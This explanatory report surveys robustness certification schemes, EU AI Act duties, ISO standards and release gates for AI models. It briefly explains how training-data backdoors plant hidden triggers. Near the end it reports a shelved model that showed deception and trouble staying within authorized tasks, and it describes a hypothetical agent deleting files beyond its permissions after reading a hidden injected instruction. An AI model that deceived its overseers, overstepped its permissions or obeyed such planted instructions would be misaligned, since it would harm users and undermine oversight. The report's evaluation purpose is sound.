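In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) of IBM Research propose a robustness scale modelled on the six levels of driving automation. Their starting point is that cars get regular inspections while AI models mostly don't.

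| Level | What the model withstands |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular; it had ordinary training |
| 1 | Natural changes in the data, such as traffic signs against a different sky |
| 2 | The worst case of one risk, such as adversarial attacks |
| 3 | Several selected risks |
| 4 | All known risks |
| 5 | As level 4, with robustness that follows human values and feedback and extends itself to new requirements |

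The proposal has no rule that a model must reach one level before it can be certified at the next. For some levels the rule would be redundant, since a model that withstands all known risks also withstands several of them. But resistance to attack does not imply resistance to bad weather, so it is unclear whether level 2 includes the requirements of level 1.

The ranking of the three sign classifiers compared earlier depends on whether level 2 also requires level 1. The all-rounder passes both the weather test and the sticker test, so it is at level 3. The candidate passes only the weather test, so it is at level 1. The rival reads 96% of signs correctly with stickers on them but fails in the rain. If level 2 requires only the sticker test, the rival outranks the candidate. If level 2 also requires level 1, the rival drops to level 0. A carmaker that asked suppliers for "level 2" could therefore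 receive a classifier that fails in the rain, and the supplier could fairly argue that it had met the contract.

Level 4 has a different problem. The list of known risks keeps growing, so a newly published attack could make an unchanged model lose its level overnight. Chen and Das also do not say how much accuracy a model must retain to count as robust at any level. An authority that adopted the scale would have to supply the metrics and thresholds.

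One proposed scheme places a gate at the point of release. Depending on the law and the application, a model could need a certain certification level before deployment, with higher levels for high-risk uses. Assessment is expected to take more work as the level rises. A fixed set of test data is probably enough to assess level 1, but from level 2 upwards the assessor has to search for inputs that make the model fail.

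Chen and Das also sketch an inspection procedure to accompany the levels, in which an inspector looks for weaknesses, repairs the model and runs the same checklist again. If the checklist includes the same test data, the procedure has the problem with resubmitted models described earlier. They illustrate the procedure with two examples, one on hidden backdoors and one on abnormal inputs, but they do not assign a level to any model.

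### Separate certificates for data, training and model

Anisetti and colleagues argue that testing the finished model is not enough, because its behaviour also depends on the training data and the training process. They propose separate, independent certifications for the data, the process and the model. Their example is the deep-learning malware detector with a recall of 0, which looks for signs of an attack in a computer's performance measurements. Its robustness certification covers an attacker who alters those measurements to hide the attack.

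| What the assessor examines | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted by an attacker | None found | Pass |
| Training process | Randomized smoothing and training on attacked samples | Neither used | Fail |
| Finished model | Recall above 0.95 on altered malicious samples | 0 | Fail |

In the scheme proposed by Anisetti and colleagues, the assessor carries out all three examinations, and passing one is not a condition for passing another. The assessor can then award a separate certificate for each part that passes, or combine the results into a single certificate under rules that whoever runs the scheme sets beforehand.

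Separate certificates could mislead a buyer. All three certifications carry the same title, robustness against attacks on the model in use, with the specific requirement added in brackets. The detector could therefore earn a "robustness" certificate for its clean training data while missing every altered sample in the test. A merged certificate avoids this only if its rule is strict enough. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a detector with clean data and the right training methods would pass even if attackers could still defeat it every time. The rule should at least require the finished model to pass its test.

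The argument for examining all three parts is that their results explain one another. Anisetti and colleagues plausibly attribute the model's failure to the missing training techniques, but they did not retrain the detector with those techniques to see whether its recall improved.

The training process would make a poor prerequisite for the model test. Gomes's image model trained on one-step attacks would meet a requirement for training on attacked samples, but a many-step attack still reduced its accuracy to zero. Anisetti and colleagues give a privacy example in which an attacker tries to work out from a model's predictions whether a certain record was in the training data. The attack fails if the application reveals only the predicted label, although nobody built special protection into the model. A gate on the training process would wrongly refuse this application even though it protects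 privacy as required.

Requiring a pass is easier to justify for the training data check, because it can catch something that the model test misses. Chen and Das describe backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a pattern to some of the training samples and changing their labels. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the pattern, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who doesn't know the pattern could run thousands of attacks on a sign classifier without showing it the yellow square that makes it read every sign as "speed limit 130". The two checks can be done in either order, but a good result on the model test should not make up for failing the data check.

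### A catalogue with thresholds from the applicant

In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues describe a Swiss scheme that the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company CertX are developing. It consists of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", such as a metric, a document or a technical method. The first version has 44 objectives and 156 means of compliance for reliability, and 29 objectives and 100 means for transparency. Later versions are due to cover safety and human control.

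For reliability, the scheme divides the inputs a system may meet into three groups. In the regular case, such as a slightly blurred photograph for the sign classifier, the system should cope with small disturbances. In the robustness case, such as a sign in thick fog, it faces large disturbances, rare situations and attacks. The remaining inputs, such as an X-ray of a hand, lie outside its operational domain. The system may perform badly on these, and the main task is to catch them before they cause an error. Billeter and colleagues do not make a pass in the regular case a condition for assessing robustness, although that would be a natural order of testing.

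The applicant sets the thresholds. Under one objective, the applicant should choose the performance metrics, justify that choice, and state the expected performance on the training and test data. Under another, the applicant has to define how much of the range of operating conditions the data should cover. Two makers of sign classifiers could therefore apply with thresholds of 85% and 60%. The assessor can question a weak justification but has no threshold of its own to compare with the applicant's.

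Billeter and colleagues apply these two objectives to a hypothetical product that finds vehicles on construction sites. They use YOLOv5, a widely used program for locating objects in images, and 12,963 photographs showing seven kinds of vehicle. The program draws a box around each vehicle. The basic measure of its accuracy is the area where this box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box has an area of 100 and they overlap by 80, the total area is 120 and the score is 0.67.

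The usual summary metric, mean average precision, depends on how much overlap counts as finding the vehicle. One version accepts an overlap of 0.5. A stricter version averages the results for ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the same program gets a lower figure. An applicant who can choose the metric can choose the version that gives the higher figure, so a pass mark of 0.8, for example, means little until the applicant states which version it used.

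The example's test set also contains too few vehicles from rare classes. Only 456 of the roughly 15,000 labelled vehicles are mobile cranes, and the test set takes 5% of each class, which leaves about 23 cranes. Even if the program found all of them, its true miss rate for cranes could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. An applicant would need a much larger test set to guarantee a low miss rate for cranes.

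### TÜV Austria's audit catalogue

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) presents a catalogue of requirements that the inspection company TÜV Austria has developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. Auditors have used it on several systems already in operation. The certificate states that a system meets these requirements, but the scheme itself has no accreditation.

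Before the test, the applicant must define the application domain and set the minimum performance. The domain definition describes how the system will be used, what technical conditions its inputs must meet, and how to draw a random sample of those inputs. The sampling procedure is easy to forget, but the test result cannot be interpreted without it.

Schweighofer and colleagues show how the choice of test sample affects a score, using a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the tester draws parts at random from production, a system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, a system that is perfect on blue parts must also get 60% of the red ones right to reach the same score. Both methods are valid, but the first measures accuracy across production,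 while the second gives each colour equal weight, which may be too much for a colour that hardly ever occurs.

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as maintaining performance under deviations from the application domain. If the maker of a sign classifier includes fog in that domain, photographs taken in fog belong to the ordinary accuracy test, and the sampling rule determines their share. If they make up 2% of the sample, a classifier that misreads every sign in fog loses only two percentage points of accuracy. The maker can prevent this by setting a separate minimum accuracy for fog or by sampling more photographs taken in it. An auditor should check how the maker has handled fog before looking at any score.

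The catalogue comes closer than the other schemes to setting an order of metrics. Auditors examine whether the accuracy figure is valid, and if accuracy on normal inputs is sufficient, they go on to assess robustness. Accuracy also came first in the sign maker's own list. Schweighofer and colleagues mention their order in passing, as a description of how they work, and give no rule for what happens to a robustness result when accuracy falls short.

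The validity check is mainly a search for data leakage, which happens when training includes information the model should not have. A well-known study of pneumonia used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and its first version split the images at random into training and validation sets. Images of the same patient were in both sets, so the model could recognize patients instead of the disease. Performance fell when the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set, so no threshold applied to the first version's figures would have been useful.

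The minimum requirements come from the business case, the law and an analysis of what could go wrong. They can include a limit on successful attacks, which then acts as a gate because statistical tests must confirm that the system meets every minimum. The required level of confidence depends on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. Leaving that decision to them is uncomfortable because other people may bear the risk as well.

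Schweighofer and colleagues give an example of a statistical test for whether a system meets a minimum accuracy. The minimum is 90%, and the system gets 94% of its test samples right. With 100 samples, the p-value is 0.117 and the system fails at the 5% significance level, but with 200 samples the p-value is 0.032 and it passes.

They want to limit the chance of any false pass across all the requirements, and mention the Bonferroni correction as a well-known way to do this. With four requirements, each test would use a significance level of 1.25%, and the system with 200 samples would fail again. This is stricter than necessary for a certificate that depends on passing every test, since an intersection-union test can use the full 5% for each one.

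The auditors ask for an analysis of how somebody might attack the system, an assessment of possible defences, and a test with up-to-date attack methods. For inputs outside the domain, the applicant has to define the abnormal situations, collect test data for each one, and show that the system detects them and falls back on a safe procedure.

The audits have turned up faults that would undermine any gate built on top of them:

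- Developers had not considered that users might attack the system.
- The test set was too small to support a conclusion.
- Frames from the same video appeared in both the training and the test data.
- The analysis of unusual cases revealed systematic weaknesses, but the developers ignored it because the overall score looked good enough.
- Developers had imitated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them.

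The last of these applies to the sign classifier, whose maker adds simulated fog, rain and snow. An auditor from TÜV Austria would probably ask for photographs taken in real fog. Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how common each fault was, so readers can use the list as a warning but can't tell from it which check catches the most faults.

### A limit set by an authority

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority, rather than the applicant, sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances to which it applies, ε. In the second stage, the developer tests the model with RoMA and gRoMA, the sampling methods described earlier. The model receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

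The two stages must happen in order, because a model can't pass or fail a test until the limit is set. But setting the limit is a decision, not another test. The proposal doesn't make any metric depend on a pass in another, and Levy and Perl leave fairness and explainability to separate rules.

Their case study is a car's automatic emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians. They borrow the limit from aviation, one failure in a billion hours of operation, and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each has a weight ω (omega) for how often the car encounters it. The requirement is

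> ω₁ × P₁ + ω₂ × P₂ + ω₃ × P₃ ≤ δ

where P is the probability of failure under that disturbance. The authority can also give each disturbance its own limit, as long as the weighted limits add up to no more than δ. Levy and Perl set the weight of sensor noise at 1, because it is always present, and give no figures for the others. With invented weights for those two, and an equal share of the risk for each disturbance, the limits would be:

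| Disturbance | Share of operating time | Highest failure rate per hour under this disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The formula lets a low failure rate under one disturbance compensate for a high rate under another. A system with no failures from sensor noise could fail at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens and stay below the total limit, although it exceeds the limit for scratches. With separate limits, the system must pass a gate for each disturbance. Levy and Perl recommend separate limits because these give engineers a definite checklist, but they define the overall risk with the sum. An authority would have to specify which rule decides and add a case for glare on a scratched lens.

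The case study has no measurements. Levy and Perl call it a structured proof of concept and say that a full validation would need a real system, an independently established limit and repeated certification as the software changes. They conclude that the procedure produces a concrete certificate for the braking system, although it could not do so in practice at the limit they chose.

The obstacle is Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses to calculate its margin of error. Levy and Perl point out that it lets the developer work out the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't carry out the calculation. For a margin t and a confidence of 99%, the sample size is

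> n ≥ ln(100) / (2t²)

Even if every estimate were zero, the margin could be no larger than 10⁻⁹, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images of pedestrians. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years, not counting the many altered copies that RoMA makes of each image. Simply counting failures would require far fewer images, 4.6 billion, with no errors on any of them. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is notoriously conservative and may cause safe models to be refused. With a margin of one percentage point, the method needs only about 23,000 images, but that margin would allow a braking system to miss one pedestrian in a hundred, which few people would accept.

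The units also differ, since the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates the probability that a random change to one image causes an error. To convert between them, the tester has to know how many images the camera takes in an hour and how many consecutive errors would make the car fail to brake. The braking system would also need the separate clean-accuracy test that gRoMA always requires.

Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling may miss a small group of disturbances that always cause a failure, which would make the model look safer than it is. They add that if the authority describes the disturbances badly, the certificate will confirm compliance with the wrong requirement, and that neither RoMA nor gRoMA has a record in industry comparable to that of the aviation standards.

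The first stage does not depend on these statistical tools. An authority could set a limit and a range of conditions, then accept any valid test, such as the zero-failure test described earlier.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who sets the threshold | Is one pass a condition for another? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | The project, from idea to product | The project team and its reviewers | Yes, from level to level, by judgement | Examples from four fields |
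| Six levels of AI robustness | The range of risks the model withstands | Not settled | No rule between levels; a level may be a condition for deployment | None |
| Three-part certification | Training data, training process, model | The certification authority | No, unless the rule for a merged certificate adds one | One malware detector, with one pass and two failures |
| Swiss scheme | Reliability and transparency so far | The applicant | No | An invented construction-site product |
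| TÜV Austria catalogue | Development, data, model, operation | The applicant, before the test | Partly: robustness comes after sufficient accuracy, and the system must meet every minimum | Audits of several working systems |
| Two-stage proposal | Failure rate under random disturbances | A public authority, before the test | No; the test depends on an earlier decision | A braking example without measurements |

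None of these schemes requires a model to pass a robustness test before it is assessed on other metrics. An authority that wants this requirement would have to write the rule itself, but it could take most of the other parts from existing schemes. TÜV Austria's catalogue provides a way to define the domain and the sample, and the data check from the three-part certification would cover backdoors.

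### Whether one threshold should apply to everybody

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend common rules on what a robustness claim must contain, how much evidence it needs, what the auditor was allowed to see and when to repeat the assessment. They argue that certification bodies should not mandate a single test, metric or threshold. The test method and threshold should instead depend on the type of system, its risks and where it will operate, and auditors should have to justify their choices.

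Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records and selected 74 papers, from which they drew 43 requirements for a robustness audit. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were a 4 or a 5, and each requirement received one of those scores from at least 71% of the practitioners. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

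About 83% of the practitioners agreed that audits should use standardized metrics where these exist, while 11% disagreed, more than for any other requirement. About 86% agreed that thresholds and tests should fit the field in which the system operates, and 4% disagreed. One respondent asked for a balance between standardization and flexibility, and another warned against overburdening low-risk systems.

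The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Every requirement described something desirable, which made agreement easy, and respondents did not have to choose between a fixed threshold and a flexible one. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings measure what practitioners consider relevant, not whether following the requirements improves audits.

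The reasons given for the advice support it better than the poll does. A threshold that makes sense for a car may be pointless for a program that sorts holiday photographs. Scores also depend on the test, since a model can reach 85% under a weak attack and fail completely under a stronger one. A fixed threshold would therefore be meaningful only if an authority also fixed the test, and developers would then train their models to pass that test.

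Levy and Perl argue for fixed limits because somebody always decides how much failure is acceptable. If no authority does so publicly, the developer does it quietly by choosing when to stop improving the model. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts that some drivers below the limit will still have accidents. With a published limit, users know what risk they are taking, and anyone can check the certificate by repeating the test. The engineers who run the test cannot derive the limit from the model's behaviour or its training data, so it has to come from outside.

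Levy and Perl disagree with Owotogbe and colleagues much less than it first appears. Levy and Perl want a separate number for each kind of use, not one for all AI systems. An authority could set it at one level for emergency brakes and at another for hospital alarms. Owotogbe and colleagues would have no reason to object, since such limits depend on the field and its risks.

The two approaches handle exceptions differently. Suppose a company runs a slow shuttle bus in a desert and sees no point in a fog test. Under the flexible approach, the auditor can leave the test out and explain why in the report. Under fixed limits, the company has to ask the authority for a different range of conditions before anyone tests the bus. This takes time, and the authority may know less about desert shuttles than the company does. But the flexible approach is open to abuse if the explanation can come after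 the result. The maker of the sign classifier, which scored 41% on the sticker test, might then try to have the test left out by claiming that stickers on signs are rare.

For a gate, when an exception is granted therefore matters more than who grants it. An authority could set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions for each kind of use, and consider exceptions only before testing. The tester would choose the attack and have to show that it is strong enough, for example with the planted weaknesses that Zimmermann and colleagues use. The tests could then improve from year to year while the limit on failures stayed the same.

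## Where a test result decides release: law, standards and company practice

The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a condition of sale for some AI systems, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Each company has to choose its own limit, and the technical standards meant to help with that choice were still incomplete in 2026.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws, as medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in a listed area such as education, employment or law enforcement.

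Under Article 15, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of these systems must be at "an appropriate level", and their performance on all three counts must stay consistent for as long as they are in use. In the instructions for use, the provider must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

The law uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the legal term covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise by accident, while resistance to attackers falls under cybersecurity. The weather test for the sign classifier would therefore concern robustness, and the sticker test cybersecurity.

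The Act also requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty, which covers accidental errors, is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. The sign maker's thresholds of 85% for bad weather and 70% for stickers happen to fit this reading.

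If taken literally, "as resilient as possible" sets no threshold, because another month of training might always help a little. Nolte and colleagues read it together with other articles of the Act, which require providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A provider can derive a numerical threshold from this reading, but two careful providers could derive different ones.

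The duties in Article 15 apply to the whole system, including its sensors, databases and user interface, while most robustness research tests only the model. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. Article 15 also lets providers achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, which a gate that tests only the model would not assess.

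Suppose a model that looks for tumours in X-rays becomes unreliable when a hospital buys a new machine. If the software around it recognizes the unfamiliar images and passes them to a radiologist, the system may comply even though the model fails a robustness test. This system would be blocked if its release depended on testing the model alone. A test of the whole system would have to include how often the software fails to recognize an image as unfamiliar.

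### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment and obtain the CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the assessment must demonstrate compliance with Article 15 and with the requirements on risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency and human oversight.

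All of these requirements are mandatory, so a provider cannot use excellent records to make up for missing robustness. The instruction to balance them gives the provider some freedom over how high to set each threshold, but it must still set one for each requirement.

Providers may assess their own systems in most of the sensitive areas that the Act lists, including education and employment. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. These are technical rules that the EU recognizes for this purpose. Otherwise an independent body has to examine the system. A medical device or other regulated product goes through the assessment that its own safety law prescribes.

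Self-assessment lets one company choose the threshold, run the test and declare the result. This is convenient for an honest provider, but a careless one could easily be tempted to misuse it. In its impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the European Commission recognized that companies would "anyway have to ensure that their product actually works" and justified the requirements as a way to make substandard operators improve.

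The Act leaves the approval of cars to vehicle law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules to that law. Article 15 would therefore affect the maker of the sign classifier only through those rules.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed sensitive areas on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until those dates, a provider can use the Act to plan its tests, but a failed robustness test does not block a sale under Article 15.

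Nolte and colleagues point out that a system need not meet the Act's requirements while its developers are building and testing it, unless they test it under real-world conditions. A hospital trial on patients would therefore need more preparation than a test on stored X-rays.

### Why the law contains no number

Tamponi and colleagues criticize Article 15 for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. They expect that providers will have to interpret too much and that the results will be arbitrary. One provider could test a recruitment program with a few spelling mistakes, another could test a similar program with missing pages and unusual career histories, and both could call their programs appropriately robust.

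Much of the vagueness arises because the Act covers uses as varied as exam marking, credit checks and medical devices. Even the disturbances that matter differ from one use to another. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist using a model to forecast the spread of a virus.

Nolte and colleagues also argue that nobody can anticipate every type of attack, and that nobody can guarantee complete protection even against a known type, because attackers adapt to each defence. A law that demanded full resistance would ban every complex model. The law could instead set a fixed percentage, but a new attack could make it unreachable, or a better defence could make it too easy to meet.

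These are good reasons to keep a number out of the Act itself, but weaker reasons to have no number anywhere. A standard for one kind of product, such as software that reads chest X-rays, could name the disturbances and set a limit, and the standards body could revise it without changing the law. Tamponi and colleagues propose something similar, in which general standards would define the terms, and standards for each field would identify the risks and guide the choice of tests. Providers could add new methods to a shared collection of methods, benchmarks and lessons from earlier projects.

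The choice of metric can matter as much as the limit. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between undisturbed and disturbed inputs, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Suppose a system examines 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a tumour:

| | Usual machine | New machine | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy images judged correctly | 940 of 950 | 940 of 950 | none |
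| Tumours found | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 40 points |
| Overall accuracy | 98.5% | 96.5% | 2 points |

If the provider allows a drop of five points, the system passes on overall accuracy but fails badly on the share of tumours found. The provider chooses the metric, so Nolte and colleagues want official standards and guidelines to explain how to choose it. They want the same guidance for "consistent" performance, which the Act doesn't define.

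### The missing European standard

The EU addresses this vagueness through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but the presumption gives providers a strong reason to do so.

The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by 30 April 2025. The most relevant here is the draft prEN 18229, whose second part will cover accuracy and robustness. In February 2026, *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) listed prEN 18229 as still in drafting, with a vote forecast for 30 September. In October, the Commission announced that the EU had published the reference to a different standard, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica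 la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems. EN 18286 concerns how a company organizes its work, so it does not provide the missing robustness test.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright restricts access even to finished standards. Patients will have an interest in reading a standard if it eventually contains the threshold that decides whether a medical system may be sold.

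### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The most detailed official texts on testing robustness come from ISO and the IEC, two international standards organizations. Their 24029 series deals only with neural networks:

| Part | Subject | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | Technical report, March 2021 | Types of method and a six-step procedure |
| 2 | Formal methods | International standard, August 2023 | How to state and prove a robustness property |
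| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft, voting closed in April 2026 | How to set thresholds, choose data and record results |

In Part 1, ISO (2021) divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical tests, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement. Each method examines one aspect, so an assessor needs several to judge overall robustness. Part 1 gives only background and sets no requirements, so nobody can pass or fail it.

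Tamponi and colleagues call the European edition of Part 1 a harmonised standard, but Mavroyiannos and colleagues list both Part 1 and Part 2 as non-harmonised and optional for the AI Act. The second description is more plausible because a text without requirements gives a provider nothing to comply with. A company that follows Part 1 or Part 2 may produce useful evidence, but it does not gain the legal presumption.

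In Part 2, ISO (2023) defines four properties that a formal method can check:

- Stability means that the answer stays the same when the input changes, as when a photograph of a car still comes out as "car" after a rotation of up to five degrees.
- Sensitivity is how far the output varies when the input changes. A provider might set a limit on how much a predicted dose may move.
- Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the answer, for example whether a network recognizes a vehicle by its wheels.
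- Reachability concerns a series of actions, such as whether an aircraft under the network's control could ever reach a state in which it collides.

Relevance is the least suitable of the four for a gate. Part 2 says that experts may disagree about it, and that two networks can rely on very different features and both be acceptable. It suggests voting as one way to settle disagreements. A provider that used relevance as a gate would have to appoint the voters before the test.

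### How the draft on statistical methods sets a threshold

Part 3 comes closest to describing a gate. The draft (ISO, 2025) requires the tester to set a threshold before the assessment and to justify it by the task, the domain and existing good practice. ISO gives 28 April 2026 as the close of voting and still listed the document as under development in mid-2026, so the final text may differ.

The draft would prevent some of the evasions described earlier. The tester has to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, so good results in daylight cannot hide poor ones at night. The tester also has to examine disturbances separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations such as fog with motion blur. If engineers adapt the network to new hardware, they should check that it still meets the thresholds.

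It offers several ways to reach a verdict. The tester can compare the drop in performance with a limit, estimate the probability that a robustness property is violated, or count how many test cases fail, for instance by swapping neighbouring letters in a sentence and checking whether the answer changes. Two further methods, based on how well the data separate into classes and on the geometry of the network's output, are suitable only for comparing networks, so neither should be used as a gate.

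The limit on the drop has the same weakness as the survival rate described earlier. With a limit of five points, the weak classifier, which falls from 60% to 58.2% in bad weather, would count as robust, while the sign classifier, which falls from 97% to 86%, would not. The draft describes robustness as building on existing performance but does not require a minimum level of performance to pass. A provider that uses this method should add that requirement.

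The draft also compares the measured failure rate directly with the threshold, without requiring a margin for chance. A network that handles all of 50 test cases correctly therefore passes at a limit of 1%, although its true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Under the draft, test data should be representative and cover the domain as fully as possible, which should lead to larger tests. But a tester who wants to limit false passes still has to add a margin for chance separately.

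### Spain's advice on certifying robustness

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to the robustness duties in Article 15, intended as non-binding advice until the harmonised standards are ready (AESIA, 2025). The guide recommends that providers document the minimum acceptable value for each robustness metric and give users a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down if it can no longer guarantee these values.

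Much of the guide follows two invented examples, a system that helps police detect false crime reports and one that ranks employees for promotion. For the police system, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each and examines how the system's answers change. The most serious error would be classifying a true report as false, because the police might then not handle it properly.

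This is a sensible first test, but replacing words at random can change the meaning of a report, as described earlier for prompts. The test might replace the "not" in "I did not know the man", so the provider would have to check the altered reports before counting a changed answer as a failure.

AESIA gives little advice on certification itself. It states that a provider can have a model's robustness certified before the model goes into service and again afterwards, and recommends considering the attacks and defences that suit the system. It names two kinds of software licence (the Hippocratic License and RAIL) and a seal from a foundation as possible mechanisms. The licences restrict how people may use software. They may discourage misuse, but they provide no evidence that a model works in fog or resists an attacker.

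The technical examples that follow are mostly ways to make a model more robust, such as training it on altered images or text. A provider still needs to test whether the training worked. The guide's annex is more useful for this because it describes formal verification and statistical tests. The formal methods come largely from the ISO series.

One piece of advice could weaken a gate. The guide recommends six steps:

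1. Set the robustness goals and metrics.
2. Plan the experiments.
3. Carry them out.
4. Analyse the results.
5. Interpret them.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough.

If the system does not reach the goal, the provider should return to whichever step will fix the problem and repeat the process until it does. The suggested changes include adding metrics, rethinking the experiments, collecting the data differently and correcting the analysis. Part 1 of the ISO series has a similar loop.

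Engineers normally work this way during development. As a rule for release, the loop would let a provider keep changing the test until the system passed. The provider can avoid this by using the loop to improve the system and then running a final test on new data, with the metric and threshold already fixed.

### Whether any of these texts orders the tests

None of these texts makes a pass on robustness a condition for assessing or counting another metric. The Act applies all its requirements at once. Part 2 of the ISO series defines its four properties without ranking them, and the draft of Part 3 sets separate thresholds without ordering them.

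They do put ordinary performance before robustness in the order of measurement. Tamponi and colleagues write that a robustness evaluation assumes a trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is already known, because the tester needs that figure to calculate the drop in performance. Measuring accuracy first is therefore a prerequisite by definition.

AESIA's guide also includes a small release gate. An automatic program runs unit and integration tests on each new version of the police system, checks its accuracy, and distributes it only if everything passes. The version must already have gone through verification and validation, where the robustness tests belong, but the final check doesn't include robustness. Adding a short robustness test to the final check would catch an update that stayed accurate on ordinary reports but became easier to confuse.

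A provider may still test robustness first, since the Act regulates the system that reaches the market. Doing so would save work only on the versions the provider rejects. Any version it sells needs an accuracy figure for the instructions and evidence for every other requirement, so the provider must run the remaining tests anyway.

### OpenAI's staged review and GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies that develop language models also use release gates. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure, in which a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

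Releasing a model in stages limits how many people a mistake can affect. Employees can report strange behaviour before the public encounters it, although they may use the model differently from customers. AESIA recommends a related method called canary deployment, in which a provider first releases a model to a small group of users and watches for problems. When only staff use the model, the company can withdraw it without disrupting paying customers.

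In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

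These reported failures concern alignment rather than robustness. Suppose a company allows an AI agent to read a folder but not alter it. If the agent deletes a file from the folder during an ordinary request, it fails an alignment test. If it deletes the file only after reading a document with a hidden instruction to do so, it also fails a test of robustness to attack. A tester can use the same measurement for both tests, the share of tasks in which the agent stays within its permissions, by taking it with and without the hidden instructions.

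In this decision, the developer treated a safety result as a reason to withhold a model it had planned to sell. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

When release depends on a safety case rather than a numerical threshold, reviewers can consider evidence that no single metric captures, such as an unexplained incident during staff use. But they could also let a strong argument in one area outweigh a failed test in another, which would make the review compensatory. To prevent that, a company can list in advance the failures that block release regardless of the rest of the safety case.

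## How long a pass stays valid

A pass applies to one version of a system, under the conditions and attacks the tester used. All of these can change after release. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing the system at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, a move to a different operating environment or the discovery of a new attack.

### What can undo a pass

A retrained model can do better on average and still fail on inputs that the old model handled. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,000 test images. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, the new model failed under attack on some images that the old one had withstood. These made up roughly 2–6% of the test images. In one replacement, robust accuracy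 rose from 58.45% to 59.35%. The new model withstood attacks on 144 images where the old one had failed, but failed on 126 that the old one had withstood.

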